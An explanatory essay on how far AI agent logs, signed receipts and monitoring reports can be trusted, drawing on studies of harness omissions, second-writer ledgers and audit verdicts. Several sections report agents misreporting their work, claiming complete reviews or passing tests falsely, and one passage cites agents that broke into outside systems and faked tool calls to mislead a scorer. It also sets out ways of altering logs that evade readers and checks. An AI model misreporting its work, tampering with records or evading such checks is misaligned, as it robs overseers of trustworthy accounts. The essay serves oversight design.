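Even with wide adoption, signed receipts would leave some gaps. An agent that edits a local file, or calls a service outside the scheme, leaves no receipt. The log's operator could return ten receipts when there are twenty, and all ten would pass every check. To detect the omission, the owner would have to scan the whole log, query several independent logs, or get a signed statement that the list is complete. A service could also collude with the operator, or sign the same event again as if it had happened twice. Because a receipt identifies only the token, a thief who used the token would leave the same kind of receipt as the agent.

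Sello has a sensible rule for stolen service keys. The owner's software rejects any receipt that the transparency log accepted after the key was revoked, whatever date the receipt carries. Suppose a thief takes a mail provider's key on Monday and the provider revokes it on Wednesday. If the thief signs a false receipt on Thursday and dates it Sunday, the software rejects it. A false receipt that reached the log on Tuesday would still pass. Moving the revocation back to Monday would exclude that receipt, but also the provider's genuine receipts from those two days.

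### False photographs with valid credentials

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera attach signed Content Credentials to images. These credentials follow an industry standard named C2PA and record where an image came from. Nikon aimed this feature, an authenticity service, mainly at media organisations and other users who need people to trust their images.

A week later, a photographer named Adam Horshack found a way round it, which he described in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025). The camera can blend two exposures into one picture, and it let the user choose an existing file on the memory card as the first. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), Horshack took a picture with a camera that had no credentials, moved its memory card to one that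 did, and shot the second exposure with the lens cap on. The black frame added nothing, so the camera produced a signed copy of the unsigned picture, which passed the official online verification tool.

Horshack later encoded an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane in Nikon's raw file format, and the camera signed that too.

The signature was valid. The camera's key had signed those bytes, and nobody had changed them since. But the claim that the camera had photographed the scene was false. The camera had accepted a file without checking its origin, then signed it. A harness that signs its log has the same weakness if the agent can place its own text where the harness expects a tool's output.

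Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate the certificates already on their cameras. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the suspension stopped new users from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud. The available verification tools did not check by default whether a certificate had been revoked, so false images continued to pass. When Horshack forced the tools to make that check, they correctly rejected his images. In August 2026, a year after the launch, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted that the service was still disabled.

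If a monitoring tool checks that the signature on an agent's receipt matches, but not whether the key has been revoked, it should report "signature matches, revocation not checked". Reporting only "valid" would imply that it had checked both.

As of December 2026, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* combines a signature with a 3D test of whether the camera captured a real subject or a flat image on a screen. The test provides evidence about what was in front of the lens, which the signature alone can't provide.

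### The browser padlock

In Nikon's case the technology had a flaw, but the padlock in a web browser misled people even though it worked correctly. The padlock meant that the connection to the site was secure, so nobody in between could read or alter the data. A criminal's site can also have a secure connection, so the padlock did not show that a site was honest.

For *It builds trust with the customers*, Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 Chrome users in the United States what the browser's padlock meant. Only 11% thought it meant a secure connection and nothing more. About 74% thought it meant that "the website is secure", and 51% that it was safe to enter data.

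The survey also showed respondents a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. Of those who saw a padlock in the address bar, 74% said they would probably continue with an order, compared with 50% of those who saw no icon. Among respondents who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, against 75% of those who understood it. The purchase was hypothetical, and the questions about trust may have drawn more attention to the icon than it would get in normal browsing. But earlier studies had also found the misunderstanding, so it is hard to dismiss.

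Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) announced that Chrome would replace the padlock with a neutral settings icon. By then over 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used a secure connection, and so did nearly all phishing sites. The padlock therefore did almost nothing to separate good sites from bad ones. Chrome 117 made the change in September 2023 (gHacks, *Chrome 117 is here*). Chrome kept the padlock in a menu, beside the connection details, and continued to warn about insecure connections.

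More precise wording may not solve the problem completely. When von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed respondents a panel with the words "connection is secure", their trust in the shop rose, although the panel gave no information about the shop's honesty. If a monitoring tool puts "signed by the operator" next to a claim, some readers will probably take it to mean "true". It would be safer to attach the label to a claim that the signature supports, such as "the operator logged this email as sent".

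### Whether to sign everything

There is a good argument for signing every record an agent leaves. Signing takes well under a millisecond per record, and nobody knows in advance which line of a log will matter. A firm that finds out after an incident can't go back and sign the original. Regulators and auditors also want protection against tampering. Birkholz and colleagues reviewed eleven compliance frameworks, including those for card payments and US federal cloud services, and found that all of them require some.

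Signing also makes lying riskier, though it can't prevent it. With regular outside checkpoints, an operator that lies has to choose its false version almost immediately, before it knows what other evidence will emerge. If the mail provider's receipt later contradicts the signed log, the operator can't revise the log to match.

This is a convincing case for signing records, provided that outside checkpoints are used too, but it gives little reason to grade a claim higher because its record is signed. Once a firm signs everything, the agent's mistaken closing message and the mail provider's receipt both have signatures, so the signatures don't help anyone choose between them. If the harness signs automatically with a key that the agent can access, the signature may not even show that the harness wrote the entry.

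Signing also creates a privacy risk because it gives firms a reason to keep agent logs, which can contain passwords, customer data and private conversations. Encryption hides the content, but details such as the time of a session may remain readable. A firm can delete the content and keep the hashes, as *aiAuthZ* does by clearing encrypted data without breaking the chain. An auditor can then confirm that a record existed but can no longer read it.

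A firm with a limited budget would probably gain more from getting a receipt from the mail provider than from signing more of its own log. The firm can also sign the agent's closing message as evidence that the agent reported sending the file, but the provider's receipt is better evidence that the email reached the provider.

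## Observed facts: why it matters who wrote the record

Most facts in a monitoring report are observed facts, backed only by the record they appear in. How much to trust them depends mainly on who wrote that record, even if the record is signed.

Suppose a coding agent finishes a job and reports that all tests pass. Four sources could bear on this claim:

| Source | Writer | What it might show | How it could mislead |
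|---|---|---|---|
| Closing message | The model | "All tests pass" | The agent never ran the tests |
| Harness log | The harness | A test command and its output | The harness dropped an entry or changed the output |
| Process log outside the harness | A second writer | A test program ran and ended with exit code 0 | The agent had weakened the tests first |
| The repository itself | Everyone who can edit it, including the agent | The code as it is now | Someone has changed the code since |

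An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, and 0 normally means success. A second writer is a component that is outside both the harness and the agent and keeps its own record of the same events.

Sources further down the table are harder for an agent to falsify, because it can misdescribe code more easily than it can make the code behave as described. But those sources give less evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

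### What agents report about their own work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' final reports with their tool calls. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service's code, and asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review. All the files for a job fitted into every model's context window, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room. The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to that file reached the model.

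By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The combined share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%.

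The jobs were deliberately demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. These rates therefore do not describe agent work in general. But nobody had pressured the agents to lie, and a user reading one of the false reports would have had no reason to doubt it.

Reports from ordinary work also leave out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,115 sessions in which developers used coding agents in their own projects. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is unavoidable, because a summary that listed 59 actions would be as long as the log. Unsupported claims are a more serious problem. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through test files without running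 any. Another reported pushing its changes to a remote repository, but its log ended with a status check and contained no push.

The study can't establish how common such claims are, because its automated check proved unreliable. A language model compared agents' claims with the logs, and a person then judged 99 of the same claims without seeing the model's verdicts. The model rated 67% of them as supported, and the person only 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall rate. A monitoring tool that uses a model to check closing messages against logs could overrate support just as much, and its developers would not notice without a similar check by hand.

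### Why "reported" can rank above "observed"

To-do lists have the same weakness as closing messages. Khan and Kumar K S found that more than half of the completed items they examined had no check to support them. Their system, Soei, separates what an agent reports from what a log shows, and its ranking of the two depends on the claim.

Soei's usual order, with "reported" above "observed", applies to claims about intent and is reversed for claims about the world. Suppose an agent adds "move the login code to a new module" to its to-do list and then opens the login file. The to-do item is the better evidence of the plan, because opening the file would fit many other plans. Once the agent marks the item complete, a successful edit in the log is better evidence that the code has moved than the mark is.

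This is a sensible design choice, but the study did not test it. A stated plan is also weaker evidence of intent than the ranking suggests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps they had planned. In sessions where an agent had both a to-do list and plans written in prose, the two matched poorly, scoring 0.275 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. A monitoring report can safely state what plan the agent wrote down, but it needs more evidence to claim that the agent was following it.

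Soei's top class, "verified", requires a check that ran after the agent's last edit. In the full design, the check must also pass, though passing does not guarantee that the code is correct. A failed check makes the claim "contested". The prototype behind the published figures detects only that a check ran, so it counts a failed test run as verification. The estimate that 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended unverified therefore leaves out episodes that ended with a failed check.

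The audit behind that estimate is weakened because the first author, whose workstation supplied all 45 sessions, also judged all the samples. For each audit, this author drew 30 episodes with a given label and read the tool names and shortened commands that followed the last edit. The label "unverified" was right in 20 of 30 episodes for the first version of the classifier, 22 for the third and 25 for the fourth. Some of the early errors were the author's own, such as dismissing quick import checks because they did not look like tests.

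The study describes these audits as blind, but each sample contained only one label, so an auditor who knew which sample they were reading also knew the classifier's answer. The confidence interval around the estimate reflects only the small size of the two final audits and doesn't account for the possibility that a second auditor would have judged the episodes differently.

Soei also inherits any errors or omissions in its source. It reads transcripts that the Copilot harness has already written, and its hash chain protects the entries only from then on. It marks an edit as applied only when the transcript shows that the edit succeeded, which excludes the 1.1% of requested edits that never took effect. But if the harness left out a failed test run, Soei would leave it out too. A claim can therefore reach "verified" when the harness's transcript is the only evidence for it.

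### What the harness leaves out or makes up

Each of these studies judged the agent against the harness's log or a transcript built from it. Dai and colleagues tested that standard in their benchmark, *Hearsay*. The name comes from the courtroom rule that a party's statement about its own conduct does not prove that conduct.

The paper's clearest example of incomplete records arose without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used coding research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. The same happens when a call contains an unrecognised setting. When GPT-5.5 ran in SWE-agent, 19 of 28 records looked complete but lacked calls the model had made. In total, 37 of its 412 calls (9.0%) were missing.

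The harness had refused nearly all of the missing calls, so the log was a fair guide to what the agent did but a poor one to what it tried to do. If the harness had refused a command to delete a database, the log would not show the attempt. The size of the gap also depended on the model. The researchers judged that 4 of SWE-agent's 28 records would mislead a reader when the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 15 when it ran on GPT-5.5. A firm that checked its logs once and then switched models could be relying on a result that no longer holds.

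Dai and colleagues then examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. They found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. Claude Sonnet 5 made these judgements and had to cite a file and line for each. A model from another vendor also found no framework that qualified. The audit needed public source code, so it could not cover products such as Claude Code. Human annotators re-checked other parts of the audit but not this finding.

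The researchers tested what a harness would add by sealing its own log. They gave the harness aider a hash chain and made it write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence, attributed to the model, saying that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered whatever the harness had written.

False entries can come from the agent as well as the harness. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that an operating system's kernel writes its own audit trail, whereas an agent's transcript sits in files that the agent's tools can modify. Some agents have tried to exploit such access. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI evaluation organisation METR of an incident in which supposedly isolated agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a scorer to read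 their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

Most harness logs are probably accurate enough for routine use. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside account and found that 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. But nothing in a misleading record distinguishes it from an accurate one.

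### Whether a careful reader can tell

Dai and colleagues tested whether an experienced investigator could notice a false record by reading it closely. They ran five coding harnesses on fourteen tasks. Eight tasks used small projects to recreate failures from real production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for at most seven minutes per attempt, for a total of 140 runs.

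Three models then read the records, along with the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code at the end, both of which the benchmark itself had produced. They had to reconstruct the agent's steps, name the fault in the code, and decide whether anyone had altered the record. For every answer, they also had to quote a passage and state whether the answer was corroborated, meaning that it rested on something other than the agent's own words. A mechanical rule then traced each quotation to its writer. Human volunteers repeated parts of the experiment.

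To study alterations, the researchers changed one place in each of 115 records by removing, rewriting or inventing an entry. They refined the changes over five rounds, until a version of the model later used as a reader could no longer reliably tell the altered copy from the original when it saw them side by side. The results therefore apply only to careful tampering.

| Reader | Named the fault | Quotations it called corroborated | Quotations the rule found corroborated | Altered records it flagged | Unaltered records it flagged |
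|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

The records were useful, since models that saw only the final code could name the fault in at most 17% of runs. But every model overrated its evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points, and between 4% and 15% of the passages they quoted did not appear in the material. Before a later set of 84 runs with GPT-5.5 as the agent, the researchers predicted that Claude Sonnet 5 would overrate its evidence by at least 10 points, and it did so by 30.

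No reader was good at finding alterations. Gemini caught the most, but it also flagged two in five genuine records, so its flags would soon stop being useful. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely flagged a genuine record, but it missed half of the alterations and found large ones no more easily than small ones.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked two of the models directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of the 14 honest ones. The invented sentence about passing tests was much easier for Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged all 14 records that contained it. DeepSeek flagged 11 of those 14, the same number as for the honest records. But when asked only what had happened, Claude Sonnet 5 quoted the invented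 sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

A monitoring tool that summarises logs with a language model is normally used to find out what happened. It should not rely on the model to judge which statements have independent support. The tool can use a fixed rule to label each passage with its writer, as the benchmark did. Five human annotators agreed with the benchmark's rule on 82 of 100 quotations.

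### A second writer

An oversight tool can compare the log with a record written by a second program. Dai and colleagues recorded activity at the two points that no harness can avoid. A proxy (a program that relays traffic) between the harness and the model kept a copy of every request and reply. Another component, around the agent's working environment, logged each program that started and each file that changed. Both wrote to a ledger that the harness could not edit.

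Software then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything only in the ledger was an omission, and anything only in the record was an invention or a rewrite. This comparison first revealed SWE-agent's missing calls. It also found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented sentences in aider's 28 false records.

The most convincing test used 84 runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The researchers fixed every rule before the first run, then altered copies of 66 records. The comparison detected 64 of the 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms about inventions or rewrites in the 84 unaltered records, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. It also reported omissions in 15 of those records, all of them real gaps in SWE-agent's logs. When the researchers later added the other two harnesses under the same rules, the comparison detected 52 of 56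 further alterations, again with no false alarms about inventions or rewrites in 56 unaltered records.

Fixing the rules in advance mattered because every harness writes some text that never passes through the model, such as error notices, and the comparison has to exempt it. In an earlier test on 115 pairs of records, the software found 109 of the alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the unaltered originals under the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. That number fell to 1 only after they read the records and added exemptions.

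The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the check tested only whether the ledger contained the sentence. A repeated sentence can be a serious lie, for instance if "all tests pass" was true at noon and someone copies it to a point after the code broke. A one-line fix stopped every attempt in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from one harness.

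A second writer has to collect its own information. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a separate program subscribes to events that the harness announces. Such a program can usefully keep its log out of the agent's reach, but it will miss any call that the harness drops without announcing it, because the harness is still its only source of information. The paper notes that each way of attaching a collector "sees only the calls that reach it". For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues closed off other routes by confining the harness to a network whose only exit was the proxy.

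The operator who runs the ledger could still rewrite it. The model provider's own copies of the calls offer some protection against this, and in the 84 runs all 708 copies matched the ledger exactly. But for the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls.

These results come from five harnesses, fourteen short coding tasks and one operator. Nobody has shown that the method works as well for an agent that runs for days, or for one that books travel and answers email. The method needs few computing resources. The proxy added about a millisecond per call, and the ledger took up 2.78 times as much storage as the records it checked, though better compression could make them about the same size.

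The risk to privacy is a more serious drawback. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 log entries, across 16 of their 45 sessions. Soei avoids storing these by keeping no message text, but the comparison in *Hearsay* needs the text, so its ledger would become a second place from which secrets could leak. A firm might reasonably limit a second writer to agents that can do real damage. Public descriptions of agent systems suggest that independent checks are rare even for these agents. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 papers and technical documents and found monitoring traces clearly described in 37, but an independent validator in only 4.

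### A genuine test result in the harness's log

Tool output is hard to classify by who wrote it. Suppose a test program prints "12 passed" and the harness copies that into its log. The program wrote the text, but the harness could have changed it while copying.

The share of quotations with support depends heavily on who wrote the record. *Hearsay* counted tool output as corroborated even when the harness had filed it, and by that rule 69% of Claude Sonnet 5's quotations had support beyond the agent's words. Only 22% had support from something written outside the harness.

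Test output in the log is good corroboration of what the agent said about the tests, since the model did not write it, but it adds nothing if the reader doubts that the log itself is faithful. A monitoring tool should therefore state both where the output came from and how it reached the log, as in "test program's output, copied by the harness", and count it as corroboration only of the agent's account.

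Dai and colleagues built a case in which this distinction matters. They modified a harness so that it replaced a failing test result with a passing one before either the model or the log received it. The proxy's copy contained the same false result, because the harness had sent it to the model. The harness's log and the ledger of model traffic therefore agreed, but both were wrong. The test program had returned a failing exit code, which the component that monitored the environment had logged. Comparing exit codes caught all 11 runs in which the harness had falsified the result and raised no alarm in 14 normal runs.

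In two of the runs, the fault was still there at the end. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported this both times when it had only the harness's record, but concluded both times that the agent had fixed the fault when it also had the ledger. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a second record can mislead if it repeats what the first writer supplied.

A faithful copy of the output can also mislead readers about what the agent knew. One harness, cline, shortened some long outputs to 8,000 characters before sending them to the model, but kept the full text in its record. If a warning appeared after the cut, the record would contain a warning that the agent never received. Supporting the claim "the agent saw the warning and carried on" requires a copy of the text the model received.

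### Looking at the outside system itself

For many claims, the overseer can check what the agent changed instead of relying on the logs. If an agent reports that it pushed its code, the overseer can look for the change in the remote repository. If the agent reports that the tests pass, the overseer can rerun them, and the result is a controlled fact about the current code.

The final state reveals much less about how the agent got there. In *Hearsay*, Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 17% of the runs it could answer when it had only the final code. This rose to 64% when it had the original test failure and a list of the code changes. Adding an outside capture of the programs, file changes and terminal output, but no harness record, raised it to 86%, close to the 91% it achieved with the harness's record. So most of what a reader needed to understand a run was available without the harness's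 log, as long as someone had recorded the run as it happened.

Without such a recording, a temporary action may leave no trace. An agent that copies a customer table, uploads the copy and then deletes it leaves the database unchanged. Inspecting the database would support the claim that the table is intact, but provide no evidence about whether the data left the firm.

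## Unknown facts: silence, lost records and claims that cannot be decided

An overseer who finds the customer table intact but has no record of the agent's uploads doesn't know whether a copy left the firm. A monitoring tool should report this as unknown. If the tool displays "no leak found" instead, many readers will conclude there was no leak.

A tool should report that an event "did not happen" only if it searched a log that was working and would have captured the event, and found nothing. US federal courts apply a similar test. Under *Rule 803* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party may offer a missing entry to prove that something did not occur if someone regularly kept a record of such matters and the other side does not show that the record is untrustworthy.

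### Five kinds of unknown

The reason a fact is unknown determines what the overseer should do next. Suppose the claim is that the agent did not send customers.csv outside the firm in March.

| Finding | State of the records | What might settle the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown: outside coverage | The email gateway has no entry, but the agent could also upload files through a browser | Network or browser logs |
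| Unknown: the sensor cannot see it | The gateway logged an encrypted attachment that it could not read | The recipient's copy, or the key |
| Unknown: record lost | A storage failure destroyed the gateway's log for 6 March | The mail provider's log |
| Unknown: records conflict | The gateway's log shows a delivery that the mail provider's log lacks | A third record, or a check of both clocks |
| Unknown: nobody has looked | The logs are complete, but nobody has searched them | A search |
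| Did not happen | Every route out of the firm passes a gateway that worked and could read all month, and a search of its complete log found no such file | Nothing more, unless someone finds another route |

Gaps in coverage are easy to miss because a log with a gap can look complete. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes one in Microsoft's product for building agents. The security company Datadog changed an agent's authentication and logging settings, shared the agent and published it. Microsoft's documentation listed all four actions as logged by default, but Datadog found none of them in the audit log, even after waiting 24 hours for late entries. The gap lasted from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. During that time, an attacker with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and switched off the logging of its conversations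 without either change appearing in the audit log.

Datadog's method of causing an event and checking whether it appears in the log is a good way to test coverage. The result is a controlled fact, but only about the day of the test. Microsoft fixed all four gaps, but by November two of the four events were missing again, and in March 2026 Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the problem. *Incident 1218* in the AI Incident Database concerns a similar report that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise files without leaving an audit entry until a fix in August 2025.

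A sensor can also register an event but miss what the overseer needs to know about it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pauses. From outside, the pause looks the same whether the agent crashed or recognised that it lacked authority. To tell which happened, the overseer needs an entry showing which tool was blocked, which condition was not met and what happened next.

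Other fields have long recorded separate reasons for a missing result. HL7's *DataAbsentReason*, part of a standard for exchanging medical records, has 15 codes, including "not asked", "asked but unknown", "masked" for information withheld for privacy or security, and "temporarily unknown" for a value that may still arrive. A monitoring tool could use "temporarily unknown" while it waits for a slow log.

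Separate codes are of little use if the tool merges them later. NIST's *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*, a format for security checklists, distinguishes "unknown", "error" and "notchecked" from "pass" and "fail". When two checks must both pass, its table combines a "pass" and an "unknown" into "unknown", but a "pass" and a "notchecked" into "pass". The second result contradicts the specification's text, which requires every part to pass. Software that follows the table can report a pass when it never ran one of the two checks.

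Even when someone has looked for evidence, they may have missed it. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on investigating simulated cyberattacks hidden in ordinary computer activity. Fixed rules specified which combinations of log records would establish each step of an attack, so the researchers could tell whether the logs lacked the evidence, the agent failed to retrieve it, or the agent retrieved it but left it out of the report. Eleven models retrieved enough evidence for an average of 44.3% of the steps that the logs could establish, and cited enough for only 25.0%. If one of these agents reports no sign of a step, that is weak evidence that the step did not happen.

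### Claims that the records cannot settle

Many monitoring claims cover a whole set of actions, some of which may be unknown. Zhao calls such a claim auditable if its policy, scope, records and decision rule are fixed in advance. An auditor who chose the rule afterwards could pick one that the agent happened to pass. The audit then gives one of three verdicts on whether every covered action met the policy:

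- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one covered action broke the policy. If the breach consists of something missing, such as an approval, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every covered action, and each action complied.
- Undecidable: the records establish neither, and the audit names the record that is missing.

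Zhao applies this rule to the March claim about policy P-7, which requires a person to approve a grant covering each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The example goes through five states of the evidence:

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which let it email any address and include an approval step | March claim undecidable |
| B | For the email of 4 March, the agent's log, grant log and gateway log all match | This email complied |
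| C | The gateway delivered an email to a press address, and the complete grant log has no grant for it | This email broke the policy; March claim contradicted |
| D | The agent's log names no grant for another email, and the grant log for that hour is gone | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log lists three external emails, and the gateway's log lists four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

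In state C, the agent's log records that someone using a named employee's account clicked a confirmation button in the chat window. But the policy requires a grant from the authorization server, and the chat window is part of the system under audit. The click shows that the interface registered a confirmation, but not that a person authorised this recipient and this file. The verdict also leaves open whether the employee wanted to send the email.

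State D also has no grant on record, but a storage migration lost the log that would have held it, so the person may have approved the email properly. Zhao treats reporting a violation here as an error and reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

The signature in state E is valid, but the fourth email still has several possible explanations. The agent may have sent it by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. To settle such cases in future, Zhao recommends that the gateway record which program sent each message.

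### Two worlds with the same log

Zhao also proves that an agent's own log can never support a claim of full compliance, however clean it looks. The proof compares two possible histories of the same month:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | a and b, both with grants | a and b with grants, c without one |
| Agent's log | a, b | a, b (the log omits c) |
| "Every email had a grant" | True | False |

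An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same entries in both worlds, so any fixed rule must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1, so a rule that is never wrong has to return "undecidable".

The argument applies to any log that only the audited party writes, because the agent could always have done one more thing and left it out. Signing the log does not help, since email c was never in it. A gateway log does help, because it would contain c in World 2 but not in World 1. Likewise, if only the audited party records approvals, the same records could exist even if nobody approved anything.

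The two worlds also show why one exception is enough to contradict a claim, while supporting it requires full coverage. One unapproved email would make "every email had a grant" false in World 1, but no number of approved emails could make it true in World 2.

#### Inaccurate writers and invented actions

The proofs assume that the audited party may omit actions but never records one it did not take, and that independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record what passes through them. Neither assumption is always true. Microsoft's audit log missed four kinds of event, even though the people who configured the agents did not control it. METR's evidence of faked tool calls shows that agents can record actions in their transcripts that they did not take.

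Without these assumptions, the agent's log still cannot rule out World 2, because dropping them only adds possible worlds that fit the same records. The verdict "contradicted" depends more on the assumptions. In state C, the gateway shows that the email left the agent's account, but only the agent's own log ties it to the agent. If that entry could be false, a person might have sent the email. The verdict also depends on the grant log being complete, since a gap like the one in Copilot Studio would make an approved email look unapproved.

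An auditor may reasonably accept a record that counts against whoever wrote it, since few operators would invent a violation by their own agent. A bug or a hijacked agent could still produce a false one, so a tool should show which records a "contradicted" verdict relies on.

Zhao's rule also requires certainty. An auditor who accepts some risk of error could treat a long, clean log from a reliable harness as evidence that violations are rare. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that the log can't establish that there were none. Nobody has yet tested the method on real records. Zhao suggests doing so by planting known violations, deleting some of the records and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

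### Receipts that reveal missing runs

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, built a verifier that gives three similar verdicts: "pass", "invalid" and "inconclusive". It checks the results of experiments on AI agents, where an operator might report only the runs that went well. Their definition of sufficient evidence is close to the two-worlds argument. If E(x) is the evidence kept from a run x, and c(x) is the truth about the claim, the evidence is sufficient when, for all possible runs x and y,

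E(x) = E(y) implies c(x) = c(y)

Evidence is sufficient to decide a claim when, for any two runs that leave the same evidence, the claim is either true of both or false of both. A verifier that always abstains does not make poor evidence sufficient, because sufficiency depends on the evidence and not on the verifier's answers.

Zhu and Chang first applied the verifier to 1,392 records from six earlier experiments, in which AI agents bought and sold in a simulated hotel market. For each experiment, it checked whether the sellers' instructions had the intended effect, whether the groups differed only in the treatment, whether the results were stable, and whether the accounts were complete. Of the 24 verdicts, four for each experiment, 11 were "pass", 1 was "invalid" and 12 were "inconclusive".

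Ten of the inconclusive verdicts arose because the experiment had never specified what the test required. The other two had a specification but too little evidence. In one, the estimated effect of a guardrail was +37.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −34.2 to 109.3, so the verifier did not confirm a stable effect. Its verdicts matched all five from an earlier manual audit, but the same researchers had done that audit, and they acknowledge that five matches do not establish accuracy.

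They then ran 30 new transactions. Beforehand, the operator signed a list of every planned run, and each run had to end with a signed receipt. With all 30 receipts, the coverage check passed. When the researchers withheld the last receipt, the other 29 still formed a valid hash chain, but the verifier compared them with the list and returned "inconclusive" for coverage. When they instead withheld the private data on what each buyer was willing to pay, coverage still passed, but every economic claim became inconclusive. The receipts contained the reported profits, but the verifier could not recompute them without the private data and so did not accept them.

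The system added only 0.021% to the models' running time and 9.9 KB of storage per transaction. Its main weakness is that one operator held all the keys. An operator could also run an experiment outside the system and leave it off the list, and then no receipt would be missing. In an exploratory test, a language model given the specification matched the verifier on only 3 of 11 cases, so auditors might also disagree about what the rules require.

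Nobody can list in advance every email an ordinary working agent will send. A gateway can serve a similar purpose to such a list by numbering each action before allowing it, so that a missing receipt leaves a gap in the numbers.

### No violations in 300 runs

Most firms can't review every run, so they review a sample. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen runs and finds no policy violations. If the true share of runs with a violation is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

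(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut used in medicine, the "rule of three". If no events occur in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n. For a clean sample of 300 runs, the bound is about 3/300, or 1%, so an agent that completes 10,000 runs a month could still have about 100 bad runs in that month.

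The true violation rate may be far below the upper bound, or even zero, so the bound should not be read as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule of three can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. But reporting only "no violations found" leaves out the sample size. *Surveillance of Wild Birds for Avian Influenza Virus* recommends that all studies with negative findings report the highest prevalence they could have missed. A monitoring tool could likewise report "0 violations in 300 randomly reviewed runs; 95% upper bound 1%".

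#### Samples that are not random

The calculation assumes that every run had the same chance of selection. Suppose the agent does 9,000 runs during the day without a violation and 1,000 at night, of which 200 break the policy. The overall rate is 2%. A reviewer who checks 300 daytime runs will find no violations and report an upper bound of 1%, half the true rate. A random sample of 300 of all runs would have about a 0.2% chance of missing every violation.

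If the 300 runs are 30 tasks performed ten times each, and the agent behaves the same way each time it repeats a task, the reviewer has seen only 30 independent cases. The bound is then about 3/30, or 10%. Runs that were never logged are a worse problem, because nobody can select them for review. A result from March also does not apply to a new version of the agent in April.

#### Reviewers who miss violations

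The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every violation. If the reviewer catches only a share s of them, the chance of finding one in a random run is p × s, and the bound becomes about 3/(n × s):

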